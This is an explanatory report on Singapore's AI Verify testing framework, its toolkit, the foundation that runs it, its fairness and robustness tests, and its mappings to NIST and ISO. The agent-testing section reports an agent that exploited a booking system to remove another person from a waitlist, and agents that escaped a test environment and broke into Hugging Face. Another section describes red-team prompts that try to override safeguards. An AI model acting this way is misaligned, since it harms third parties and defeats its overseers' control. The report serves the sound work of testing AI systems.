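# AI Verify: Singapore's AI testing framework, its software toolkit and the foundation that runs them

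## What AI Verify is and who runs it

AI Verify is a voluntary scheme for testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems and reporting the results. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a state agency for the digital and media industries, developed it and released a first version in 2022. A company that uses it usually tests its own system.

Suppose a bank wants to show that its credit-scoring model treats applicants fairly. Its engineers install AI Verify's software on the bank's own computers, so the model and customer data stay within the bank. They load the model and some test data, name the attributes that should not affect a decision, such as sex or age, and run the technical tests, which are measurements made by running the AI system on data or prompts. Staff then complete a list of process checks, answering yes, no or not applicable to whether the bank has documentary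 evidence, such as a written risk assessment, of each stated practice. The software compiles the measurements and answers into a report that the bank can show to its board, its customers or a regulator.

Such a report is a form of assurance, the industry's term for evidence from the company or an outsider that is supposed to justify trust in an AI system, but it is not a certificate. According to *AI Verify*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, IMDA set no thresholds for the pilot version. A company could not pass or fail; it chose its own benchmarks and showed how its system did against them. Since the first release, IMDA has attached the same disclaimer that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and that a system that has gone through it may still be biased or unsafe. The report shows how the model scored on tests that its owner ran and which documents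 the owner has on file.

Three things share the name AI Verify. The AI Verify Testing Framework is a checklist of outcomes, processes and evidence under eleven governance principles: transparency, explainability, repeatability, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being. The AI Verify toolkit is the software in the bank example. It runs technical tests on traditional AI (models that classify or predict), records the process checks and produces the report. It cannot test generative AI (models that produce text or images), according to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*. A separate tool, Project Moonshot, covers generative AI applications. The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA that maintains the framework and the tools. Since October 2026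 it has also accredited outside testing firms, under a scheme reported in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (14 October 2026). Official releases mostly use "AI Verify" for the framework and toolkit together, but a conference biography of the Foundation's director uses it for the Foundation.

### From guidance to tests

Singapore began with a voluntary guide for private companies that use AI, the Model AI Governance Framework, which it launched at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in 2019. A second edition followed in 2020. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the country's privacy regulator, oversaw this work. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guide rests on two principles: decisions that companies make with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should put human well-being and safety first. The guide gives practical advice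 on internal governance, human involvement in decisions, data and model management, and communication with the people affected. For example, to decide how closely a person should supervise a decision, a company rates the probability and severity of harm from a wrong decision.

The second edition of the main guide came with a compendium of real cases and a checklist, the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations, which companies could use to compare their own processes with the main guide. But a company could complete the checklist and announce that it governed its AI responsibly, and customers would have little besides its word. *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site from the time of the pilot, said that voluntary self-assessment "is a start" but that companies would have to demonstrate responsible use objectively and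 in a way that others could verify.

Pressure also came from abroad. In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper with plans for AI legislation. Drafts of the EU's AI Act followed, and the law was likely to apply to companies outside Europe. The PDPC kept its approach voluntary but, in the Future of Privacy Forum's reading, it expected closer oversight of AI in future and saw a growing need for different countries' rules to be compatible.

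Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, announced AI Verify at Davos on 25 May 2022. The launch release, the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), described it as a "minimum viable product", a version with just enough features for early users to test and criticise. IMDA had four aims for it. It wanted companies to be able to show customers and employees that their systems performed as claimed. It wanted to help firms selling in several countries find what those countries' frameworks had in common, and began mapping the frameworks to its own. It wanted the practices and benchmarks of pilot users to feed into international standards through the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, in which Singapore takes part. It also hoped that a local testing community of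 developers, toolmakers, advisers and researchers would grow up around the tool. The post on the OECD site also raised the possibility of independent testing firms, with certification bodies to approve their reports.

The pilot made companies' claims somewhat easier to check by adding measurement and a common format to what had been a questionnaire. Yet the company still held the model and the data, chose what to test and decided who saw the report. An outsider could compare the company's claim with the stated result, but could not rerun the test without the company's help. The ministry presented self-testing as an advantage because it let firms "maintain commercial requirements while providing a common basis to declare results". Disclosing so little made companies more likely to take part, but it also made their reports weaker evidence. The pilot was also narrower than the later scheme,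 assessing eight of the eleven principles and leaving security, data governance and inclusive growth for later.

Eleven organisations had tried the pilot or commented on it before the launch: Amazon Web Services (AWS), DBS Bank, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines, the IT company NCS (with the Land Transport Authority), Standard Chartered Bank, UCARE.AI and X0PA.AI. The ministry did not say which ran tests and which only gave feedback. A year later the pilot had "attracted the interest" of over 50 companies, including IBM, Dell, Hitachi and UBS, according to Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI*, a reprint of an IMDA press release. The number that tested a system and completed a report may have been much lower.

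### Why Singapore chose a voluntary route

The Future of Privacy Forum gives two reasons for Singapore's approach to AI regulation. First, the government sees AI as a way to develop the economy and improve people's lives, and it did not want heavy rules to drive off innovation and investment. Second, Singapore expects to have to adapt to AI rules set elsewhere because it is too small to influence them. The European Union can count on foreign companies to follow its rules for the sake of access to its market, but Singapore lacks that leverage. It therefore chose to "take the world where it is" rather than write its own distinct principles, which would mostly have given companies one more document to reconcile with the others.

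This argument explains where Singapore's principles came from better than it explains why they are voluntary, since a small state can also copy a foreign rule into its own law. Singapore's size does account for its decision to align the eleven principles with those of the EU and the OECD instead of inventing new ones. It may also account for the effort Singapore put into testing methods, because no large power had yet set the terms in that area and a small state with a working tool could hope to influence the standards.

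In a June 2023 press release, which Microsoft reprinted, IMDA argued that regulation cannot be effective until the technical tools and standards to support it are ready, and that most of these were still under development. It said governments should first see whether existing laws, such as those on data protection or particular sectors, would be enough with some updating, and that strict rules on open-source models could hinder collaboration. For these reasons Singapore did "not currently intend to implement general AI regulation", though IMDA added that its work on tools and standards was laying the groundwork for future regulation. On this account, voluntary testing prepares for law, and the case for relying on it weakens as the tests mature.

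IMDA is willing to use binding rules. Its 2024/25 annual report, *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future*, calls its approach to the digital world "balanced, fit-for-purpose" and describes a code that requires designated social media services to protect users from harmful content and submit yearly safety reports for publication. IMDA could have asked something similar of companies that use AI, and its choice not to reflects a judgement about AI in particular.

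### The Foundation

Teo launched the AI Verify Foundation on 7 June 2023 at a technology conference in Singapore. IMDA said that the science of AI testing was young and that no agency could develop it alone, so it wanted companies and researchers around the world to contribute. Seven "premier members" were to set the strategic direction and the development roadmap: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company owned by the state investor Temasek. The general members included Adobe, DBS, Meta, SenseTime and Singapore Airlines. Copies of the launch release differ on how many general members there were. Microsoft's reprint gives more than 50, while AAP's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* gives more than 60.

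The companies had commercial reasons to join, and some said so. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, IBM said its AI governance product supported the framework, and Aicadium looked forward to independent laboratories for testing AI, which it called an essential part of the industry.

Membership has since grown to 200 companies, three times as many as a year earlier, according to IMDA's annual report for 2024/25. The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* now lists nine premier members. AWS, Dell and Resaro, a Singapore firm that tests AI systems, have joined, and Aicadium has moved from premier to general membership. Many of the general members sell testing, auditing or advice. The AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say* includes the inspection company Bureau Veritas, the audit firm BABL AI and the insurance specialist Armilla,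 along with users of AI such as Bosch and the insurer AIA. In it, the software company Amdocs says that it will build the toolkit into the services it sells. The membership figure therefore gives a fair idea of the size of IMDA's network, but not of how many AI systems have been tested.

Under the AI Verify Foundation's membership charter, each premier member appoints one representative to a governing committee, and these representatives elect a chair. The chair may appoint other people to the committee, but they have no vote. A quorum is two-thirds of the premier members' representatives, decisions need a majority, and the chair breaks ties. With nine premier members, the quorum is six, and four of those six can make a decision. Eight of the nine are companies, so on paper they could outvote IMDA, and six of them could amend the charter. Meetings are confidential unless the committee decides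 otherwise.

The committee's powers are modest, however. It sets the direction of product development, promotes the Foundation and gives guidance on strategy and membership. According to a footnote in the charter, premier and general members have a contract with the Foundation but are not members of it under Singapore's Companies Act, and have none of the rights that such membership carries. IMDA owns the Foundation outright, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation* page. So the companies have a real say over which tools the Foundation builds, but the state keeps legal control. The arrangement still deserves some scrutiny, because Google and Microsoft sell the kind of AI systems that the tools test, and Resaro sells tests. Resaro's conflict of interest is limited, at least formally, because the charter does not list accreditation among the committee's tasks.

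Neither the charter nor the Foundation's public description of itself gives the names of committee members, membership fees or sources of income. The nearest thing to information about money is the Foundation and IMDA's statement that they are working towards paying part of the testers' fees in a programme that pairs companies using generative AI with outside testers. Shameek Kundu was the Foundation's executive director as of April 2025, according to SCAI's *Shameek KUNDU* (2025). He was chief data officer of Standard Chartered until 2020 and then worked for TruEra, a Californian AI-testing start-up.

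### What open-sourcing the code changed

During the pilot, only organisations registered with IMDA could obtain the toolkit. In June 2023 IMDA put the code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use it, alter it and build commercial products on it. The toolkit packages well-known open-source libraries for measuring fairness, robustness and explainability, so much of its content was already public. The new parts were IMDA's interface for guiding users through the tests, its record of process checks and its report.

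Because the code is open, a sceptical reader of a report can now inspect how a score was produced, which makes the claim somewhat easier to check even when the company keeps its model and data private. Outsiders can also extend the toolkit with plug-ins. They contribute their code under the same licence and sign a statement about its origin, and a company that creates something new with the toolkit keeps the rights to it. In April 2025 the toolkit incorporated Veritas, a set of tests for financial institutions that reflects the requirements of Singapore's central bank. The Future of Privacy Forum had argued that AI Verify would need to be free or nearly free for companies to adopt it widely. The open licence met that condition for the software, but a company must still find staff to prepare the data and gather the documents.

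When users had to register for the toolkit, IMDA knew who they were. Now that access is open, a company can download it and test a model without telling anyone. This fits poorly with the pilot's aim of collecting benchmarks from many users, because the benchmarks depend on companies choosing to share their results. The AI Verify Foundation invites users to write up their experience on its website, but its six questions don't cover test scores. They cover the company's background, the system it tested, its reasons for using AI Verify, the difficulties it met, the lessons it drew and its views on trustworthy AI.

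## How a system is checked and tested

A company that applies AI Verify fills in a checklist and, if the toolkit supports its model, runs a few technical tests. The current checklist, the *AI Verify Testing Framework* (2025) by IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, lists 112 processes, or steps a company should take, under the eleven principles. Ten of the processes apply only to generative AI and eight only to traditional AI, so 102 apply to a traditional system and 104 to a generative one.

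| Principle | What the company should achieve | Processes, traditional AI | Processes, generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Tell people that AI is in use, what it is for and where it falls short | 12 | 13 |
| Explainability | Assess which factors led to a decision | 2 | 1 |
| Repeatability | Get consistent results and trace how the model produced them | 12 | 10 |
| Safety | Reduce the risk of harm to a tolerable level | 11 | 17 |
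| Security | Protect the system and its data from unauthorised access | 14 | 14 |
| Robustness | Keep the system working despite attacks and unexpected input | 9 | 10 |
| Fairness | Avoid unintended discrimination | 10 | 6 |
| Data governance | Keep track of the quality, origin and lawful use of data | 5 | 6 |
| Accountability | Make particular people and suppliers responsible | 16 | 16 |
| Human agency and oversight | Let people step in and override the system | 9 | 9 |
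| Inclusive growth, social and environmental well-being | Consider the effects on society and nature | 2 | 2 |

### From principle to evidence

Under each principle, the framework lists outcomes, the processes that should lead to them, and the evidence that would show a company has carried out each process. The explainability section is short enough to trace in full, from outcomes to evidence.

Outcome 2.1 is that the company runs explainability methods on each model it develops, so that users understand what influences the model's output. In Process 2.1.1, the company uses a technical tool to calculate how much each feature (an input such as income or age) contributes to the model's predictions. The tool's numerical results are the evidence. This technical test applies only to traditional AI.

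Outcome 2.2 is a preference for models that are easier to explain, such as decision trees, whose rules a person can read. Under process 2.2.1, which covers both kinds of AI, a company that chooses a less explainable model writes down its reasons, the risks and the trade-offs, and that document is the evidence. A bank could therefore choose an opaque model, document why it predicts defaults better, and answer yes. Process 2.2.1 also includes applying explainability techniques as the system develops, but the listed evidence covers only the choice of model.

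Most of the framework resembles 2.2.1. Only five of the 112 processes are labelled "technical testing", and only three of those apply to any one system. For traditional AI, they measure feature contributions, robustness and fairness; for generative AI, they measure safety, robustness and harm to particular groups. The other 107 processes, including all 14 on security, call for documents such as policies, training records, logs and messages to customers. Some of these documents would record tests, for example of whether a model gives consistent output for the same input, but the company itself chooses the method and sets the acceptable limits.

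A yes on a process check shows that a document exists, but an auditor would have to read it to judge its quality. Some of the evidence also doesn't closely match the outcome it is meant to support. Under robustness, for example, a company should consider whether the system's own operation could undermine the data it learned from, such as through feedback loops. The evidence for this is a model card, which briefly describes the model and its intended uses, risks and limitations. The same card is also evidence for a different outcome, on the consequences of low accuracy.

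The published totals for the checklist differ because they cover different versions of it. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* gives 85 "testable criteria" for the checklist in version 2.0 of the toolkit, which is for traditional AI. The 2025 framework has 88 outcomes, 84 of them relevant to traditional AI. Outcomes were called "testable criteria" in the pilot, so the 85 are probably outcomes from a slightly different edition.

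The check counts on the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* web page add up to 106. They follow the generative AI version of the framework, which omits check 2.1.1 and so has only one explainability check, and they match that version's figures for seven of the eleven principles. Because the checks differ between versions, a claim to have completed "all the checks" means little without the version.

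### What the toolkit measures

The toolkit feeds data into a model and analyses the output without examining the model's internal workings (black-box testing). It accepts models that learn from labelled examples to sort cases into two or more categories or to predict a number, and it works with tables and images. According to the AI Verify Foundation's quick-start instructions, the supported programming libraries are scikit-learn, TensorFlow, XGBoost, LightGBM and PyTorch. These cover simple methods such as logistic regression as well as random forests and neural networks. The company supplies the model file, test data, the correct answers (the "ground truth") and a background dataset that represents the population.

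For explainability the toolkit offers three methods. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide a prediction among the features. Suppose that a model gives the average loan applicant a 70% chance of repaying. With only one applicant's income filled in, the prediction rises to 80%; with only her debts, it falls to 60%; with both, it is 74%. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes after the debts, so its Shapley value is the average, 12. Debts take away 10 points or 6, which averages to −8. The two values add up to the 4 points between this applicant and the average one. In general, the value of feature i among n features is

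φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S have the applicant's own values.

A partial dependence plot shows how predictions change with one feature. To plot income, for example, the software sets every applicant's income to the same figure, leaves the rest of their data alone and averages the predictions, then repeats this for other incomes. Some of these applicants will be implausible, such as people with tiny incomes and huge mortgages. Accumulated local effects reduce this problem. For each narrow band of income, the software takes only the applicants already in it and measures how the prediction changes from the bottom of the band to the top. It then adds up the changes across the bands.

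All three methods describe what the model does. If a plot shows approvals falling with age, the bank still has to decide whether that is acceptable. Explaining a refusal to a customer is a separate process under transparency.

The robustness tests compare accuracy before and after a change to the data. For tabular data, an adversarial algorithm alters the test records in ways likely to mislead the model. For images, the toolkit adds defects at several levels of severity. The defects available in the AI Verify Foundation's software packages include random noise, several kinds of blur, rain, fog and snow, and changes to brightness, contrast, compression and tilt. A large drop in accuracy is a clear warning, but a small one is reassuring only about the kinds of change tested.

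### A loan model that is both fair and unfair

The fairness tests compare a model's error rates across groups, and the result can depend entirely on which error rate the company picks. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay, and approves everyone predicted to do so. The model wrongly approves 20% of defaulters in both groups (8 of 40 in group A and 10 of 50 in group B), but it wrongly refuses 10% of repayers in group A (10 of 100) and 30% in group B (15 of 50).

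A false negative is a person who would repay the loan but is refused. The false negative rate is 10% in group A (10 of the 100 people who would repay) and 30% in group B (15 of 50), so a creditworthy person in group B is three times as likely to be refused. A false positive is a person who is approved but defaults. The false positive rate is 20% in both groups, so the model treats them equally by that measure.

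| Measure | What it counts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | Refused repayers, as a share of all repayers | 10% | 30% |
| False positive rate | Approved defaulters, as a share of all defaulters | 20% | 20% |
| False omission rate | Refused repayers, as a share of everyone refused | 24% | 27% |
| False discovery rate | Approved defaulters, as a share of everyone approved | 8% | 22% |
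| Selection rate | Approved applicants, as a share of all applicants | 70% | 45% |

The toolkit calculates ten fairness metrics. Eight of them amount to four comparisons, because they come in pairs of rates that add up to 100%. For example, if a lending model rejects 30% of applicants who would repay, it approves the other 70%, so the gap between groups is the same size for both rates.

As the AI Verify Foundation acknowledges in its guide to the metrics, more than 20 exist and no model can satisfy them all. The loan example shows why. In group A 71% of applicants are repayers, against 50% in group B. Suppose that the bank improved the model until it refused only 10% of repayers in group B as well. It would then approve 45 repayers and, as before, 10 defaulters. Both error rates would now be equal across the groups, yet 18% of approved applicants in group B would default, against 8% in group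 A. (The guide also prints its one-line definitions of false negative and false positive rate parity the wrong way round, so a bank that relied on them would read its own result backwards.)

To help with the choice, the toolkit includes a "fairness tree", which the Foundation adapted from Aequitas, an existing fairness tool. The user first names the sensitive features, the benefit at stake (here a loan), and the groups who should and should not receive it. Three questions follow:

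1. Does fairness in this case mean equal representation, avoiding wrong predictions or making correct ones?
2. Whose treatment matters most: for example, qualified people who miss out, or unqualified people who benefit?
3. Does the final decision depend heavily on the model?

The third question determines whether the denominator is the people who truly belong to a category or the people the model puts in it. In the guide's example, an employer cares most about offering jobs to qualified candidates and has a person make the final decision. The tree leads to true positive rate parity, which compares the share of qualified candidates the model picks out in each group.

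By the same logic, a bank that worries about refusing people who would have repaid, and has staff review each case, would use the false negative rate and find a gap of 20 points. If it let the model decide instead, it would use the false omission rate, and the gap would shrink to 3 points. If it kept the staff review but worried about approving people who then default, it would use the false positive rate and find no gap. Each choice is defensible, so a bank that wanted a flattering result could choose the answers that produce one.

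There is some protection against this. According to the toolkit's instructions, the AI Verify Foundation's *9 select fairness metrics using fairness tree*, users document the reasons for their answers. The software can also display every metric, not only the selected ones, and a reader of a fairness report should look for the full set. The reader should also check how the ground truth was established. A bank normally finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, and the false negative rate depends on that estimate.

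### Why there is no pass mark

The toolkit would report the 20-point gap but not whether it is too large. The output format in the AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Metrics Toolbox for Classification* has a value for each group but no field for a limit.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, IMDA left thresholds out of the pilot because AI, its uses and the methods for testing it were changing too quickly. IMDA planned to develop metrics and thresholds for particular contexts as more companies used the scheme, and to add them to the framework. Regulators, industry associations or standards bodies might define the values. Three years later, the 2025 framework still left the decision about thresholds to the company. For generative AI, it named the system's owner, the product manager and the risk team as people who might judge whether the scores were acceptable.

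IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) makes a newer argument, that no universal baseline can suit every application built on a large language model (LLM), the type of model behind chatbots. It says each organisation must set its own, because a medical diagnosis app, for example, needs greater accuracy than one that answers general customer enquiries. This is a good argument against using one number for every system, but a much weaker one against a separate threshold for consumer credit or for screening job applicants, which is closer to what IMDA originally planned. Without such thresholds, two banks can get identical scores on the same tests and reach opposite conclusions about whether their models are fair enough.

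### Testing generative AI

The framework covered only traditional AI until 29 May 2025, when IMDA and the Foundation released the current version. The ten processes that apply only to generative AI include labelling AI-generated content, tracing where content came from, blocking illegal material, detecting personal data in output and reassessing risks after further training. The Foundation provides a separate software tool that records the process checks for generative AI and produces a summary report.

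The framework lost some of its measurements when it was extended to generative AI. The explainability test doesn't apply, and neither does the comparison of error rates between groups, because a chatbot's free-form answer is rarely just right or wrong in the way a loan prediction is. According to the framework, explaining a particular output may be impossible, and accountability and clear communication can serve as substitutes. Safety and fairness are checked with benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts with a scoring method, and with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

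Project Moonshot is the AI Verify Foundation's software for benchmarking and red-teaming, released as an open beta in May 2024. The foundation's *Components of Moonshot* describes how a benchmark works. A company connects its application, and Moonshot sends it prompts from a dataset and records the replies. A "recipe" combines the dataset with a metric and a grading scale, and a "cookbook" groups several recipes. The metric can be as simple as checking whether a reply exactly matches the expected answer. For open-ended replies, a second, stronger language model does the grading, so any errors it makes carry over into the score.

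In the Foundation's example, a benchmark tests whether an application refuses requests that could expose private data. The application answers a prompt it should have refused and receives a score of 50% and a grade of C. The grade comes from the recipe's grading scale, so it does not replace the missing thresholds. For red teaming, Moonshot lets testers hold conversations with several applications at once and supplies tools for varying the prompts. Red teaming can uncover failures that a fixed benchmark doesn't cover, but the findings depend on the testers' skill and time.

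Moonshot supplies the means of running tests, while the Starter Kit for LLM applications is about which tests to run. IMDA published version 1.0 in January 2026 after consulting more than 60 companies and drawing on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a programme of real-world tests. The kit is voluntary and mainly concerns tests before release. It deals with whole applications, including their filters and instructions, because these are what the public uses. An earlier version covered four risks, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*; version 1.0 covers five:

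- **Hallucination and inaccuracy.** Testers check whether answers are correct within the application's subject, and whether it makes things up when a question falls outside it.
- **Bias in decision making**, the new addition. Testers compare outcomes across groups, or change one attribute, such as an applicant's sex, and see whether the recommendation changes.
- **Undesirable content.** Testers measure how often the application produces toxic, illegal or policy-violating material and how easily a user can elicit it.
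- **Data leakage.** Similar tests look for the disclosure of sensitive information.
- **Vulnerability to adversarial prompts.** Testers try to override the application's safeguards, either directly or through material that it reads.

For undesirable content and data leakage, the kit also includes a test of helpfulness, because an application that refused every request would get a perfect score if refusals were the only measure. When the overall results are poor, testers examine components such as the input filters to find the cause.

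IMDA recommends public benchmarks for some of these risks and is developing others for Singapore's law, facts and social context. It offers none for biased decisions or data leakage, because what counts as fair or sensitive depends on the application. Companies must design those tests themselves, which takes more expertise than running an existing benchmark and makes results harder to compare across companies.

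### Testing agents

An AI agent uses other software to carry out tasks with little supervision, and it can get a good result by a bad method. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to book a gym class in Australia. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user had a place in the class could have missed this.

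On 14 October 2026 IMDA announced its Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems, which covers the agent's actions during a task as well as the final output. Testers examine which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided at each stage, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. AsiaOne lists four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. The last step matters because an agent in use can meet situations nobody thought to test. IMDA developed the kit with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel.

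Testing is more demanding when it covers the whole task, because testers need complete logs and must know which actions the user and the company would have allowed, which is harder to specify than a correct answer. In *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo pointed to the added complexity of systems in which several agents work together, and said that "eventually we will need standards" for what is good enough. The test environment must also prevent the agent from escaping. As Chee recounts, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI software, to complete a task.

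## What the mappings to NIST and ISO establish

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation offer three crosswalks, which are tables showing which items of AI Verify correspond to which items of another framework. Two cover guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency for standards and measurement. The third covers ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The aim is to spare companies from starting again when a client asks about a different framework. For example, a bank that has worked through AI Verify for its credit-scoring model may have an American client who asks about US guidance or a European client who wants an ISO certificate.

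Items that "correspond" in the AI Verify crosswalks may be only loosely related. NIST's *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (2024), a guide to comparing cybersecurity and privacy documents, defines a crosswalk as a mapping that shows two items are related without describing how. One item might contain the other, help to achieve it or merely overlap with it. Mappers can specify the relationship with labels such as "equal", "subset of", "supports" and "intersects with" (for items that overlap but each have content the other lacks). The AI Verify crosswalks have no such labels, so a reader has to open both frameworks and work out each relationship.

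A crosswalk is therefore weaker than equivalence, mutual recognition or certification. If two items are equivalent, a company that meets one also meets the other. Under mutual recognition, authorities in two countries agree to accept each other's results, so a company doesn't have to repeat a test abroad. In certification, an outside body checks a company against a standard's requirements and vouches that it meets them.

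Some descriptions of the first crosswalk suggested that it achieved more. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, said in *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* that the two governments had made their AI governance frameworks interoperable by completing it. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, in *Fostering Cross Border AI Deployment* (2023), saw it as a step towards "technical standards equivalency". NIST is more cautious. It warns on its *Crosswalk Documents* page, which lists such tables, that a listing does not imply that NIST endorses the other framework or that either framework fully covers the other.

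### The NIST framework and the ISO standard

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use in January 2023 (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, 2024, a later supplement on generative AI). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* summarises the framework's four functions. To "govern", an organisation sets up policies, responsibilities and a culture of managing risk. To "map", it works out who will use a system and whom it could affect, so that it can decide whether to build the system. To "measure", it analyses and tracks the risks, for example by testing. To "manage", it devotes people and money to the risks it has found.

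The four functions are divided into 19 categories, which are divided into subcategories. The supplement, the Generative AI Profile, adds suggested actions under many of the subcategories. For example, GV-6.1-004 is the fourth action under Govern 6.1, which concerns risks from other companies' products and data. Not every action suits every organisation. For example, NIST says that actions for a model's developer may be irrelevant to a deployer.

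ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation directs its work on AI. ISO describes it as the first international standard to do so. According to *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System*, a guide from the certification body NSF, clauses 4 to 10 cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Annex A adds controls for risks specific to AI.

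A company can hire an outside body to certify it against the standard. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) sets out what such a body must do to show its competence. *ISO 42001 Explained*, by the certification body DQS, notes that the standard dates from December 2023 and that the accreditation arrangements behind the certificates are still developing.

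The ISO certificate covers the management system, whereas an AI Verify report covers a particular AI system. A bank could therefore be certified and still have an unfair credit model, or have excellent fairness scores and fail its ISO audit because its managers never reviewed whether their procedures worked.

### Who made the three tables

IMDA and NIST made the October 2023 crosswalk under a government programme, the Singapore–US Partnership for Growth and Innovation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, NIST was running public working groups on its framework when AI Verify appeared in 2022, and the two agencies began to cooperate. They matched AI Verify to the framework's 19 categories, often assigning many checklist items to a single category. For Govern 4, which covers a culture that considers and communicates risk, the table in NIST (2023) lists Safety 4.1 to 4.6, Fairness 7.1 to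 7.9 and several other items. Readers therefore have to go through much of the checklist to find out which documents would satisfy Govern 4.

The ISO table came out in June 2024. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* names no author and mentions no involvement by ISO or the IEC, so it is best read as the Foundation's own interpretation of the standard.

IMDA supplied the May 2025 table, which maps AI Verify to the Generative AI Profile, and NIST (2025) hosts it. NIST staff check that a submitted crosswalk represents NIST's own framework accurately, but they do not promise to check how it represents the other framework. This table is much more precise than the earlier two because it lists 212 NIST actions and gives at least one AI Verify process for each.

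### One supplier check and eight NIST actions

Suppose the bank builds a customer chatbot on another company's language model. Under process 9.7.1 in AI Verify, which covers suppliers, the bank should tell all parties their responsibilities, sign contracts that set out what it expects, monitor suppliers' performance and assess the risks of using their models. As evidence, IMDA lists communication about responsibilities and an assessment of the supplier, which should include due diligence on data privacy and other risks.

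IMDA matched this one process to eight NIST actions. The last column below gives an estimate of how much of each action a "yes" would show if the bank had only the listed evidence.

| NIST action | What NIST suggests | What 9.7.1 has in common with it | How much a "yes" would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV-6.1-004 | Keep contracts that specify ownership, usage rights, quality, security and the tracing of content | Asks for contracts with similar terms | Some: the evidence may be a message about responsibilities, not a contract |
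| GV-6.1-005 | Set up a framework to assess and monitor suppliers | Asks for such a framework | Some: an assessment, but not continued monitoring |
| GV-6.1-006 | Include a contractual right to evaluate suppliers' processes | Mentions evaluation as a contract term | Little: no one has to produce the clause |
| GV-6.1-009 | Extend due diligence to intellectual property, privacy, security and other risks | Asks for due diligence on privacy and other risks | Most |
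| MG-3.1-001 | Apply the organisation's risk limits and controls to outside models and data | Mentions risk tolerance | Little: the evidence omits it |
| MG-3.1-002 | Test for supply-chain risks such as poisoned data and malware | Asks for an assessment of supply-chain risks | Little: a questionnaire would do |
| MG-3.1-003 | Reassess risks after further training or for a new use | Nothing specific | None |
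| MG-3.1-005 | Review model cards and similar documents | Asks for the same | Some: the assessor may have read them |

So the bank could answer yes to 9.7.1 and have good evidence for only one of the eight actions. AI Verify has a better match for MG-3.1-003 in process 4.3.2, under which a company re-evaluates a model when it trains the model further or adapts it to a new field, but IMDA did not link the two.

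The match works better in the other direction. A bank that carried out all eight NIST actions would have done nearly everything in 9.7.1, except perhaps tell every party what it was responsible for. An unlabelled crosswalk doesn't show this difference. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2025), a private mapping of the same Profile, labels its links and scores their strength. It links Govern 1.1, on legal requirements, to one of the framework's controls with the label "intersects with" and a strength of 5. Most of the eight links above would probably get the same label.

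The table gives every NIST action a match, but it omits 48 of the 104 AI Verify processes for generative AI. It includes none of the processes on repeatability and only one of the nine on human oversight. A company that followed the Profile would have to check nearly half of the generative AI processes without help from the table. Some of those processes may well correspond to parts of NIST's main framework that the Profile leaves out. IMDA also linked four NIST actions on generative AI to fairness processes that its own framework reserves for traditional AI. All four actions have other matches, so the error does little harm, but a company using the generative AI checklist would not find those fairness processes there.

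### What the tables leave out

The 2023 crosswalk covers AI Verify's process checks but not its technical tests. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that NIST's framework has no testing software to match the tests with. This is a weak reason, because a test can help carry out a NIST recommendation even if NIST has no equivalent tool, as two of the Forum's own examples show. Under Measure 2.9, NIST suggests explaining a system by showing which features matter most, which AI Verify's explainability test does. Under Measure 2.11, NIST suggests comparing error rates between groups, as AI Verify's fairness test does.

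By 2025 IMDA had changed its practice and linked all three technical tests for generative AI to actions in the Profile, although the Profile has no testing software either. The tests for traditional AI still have no official match.

The ISO table has a larger gap, because it covers the controls in Annex A but none of the main clauses, which contain the requirements for the management system itself. The bank could use the table to gather documents on subjects such as data quality or the AI system's life cycle. The table wouldn't help with leadership, performance evaluation or the other subjects of clauses 4 to 10, which an auditor would also examine.

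### Old numbers in a new framework

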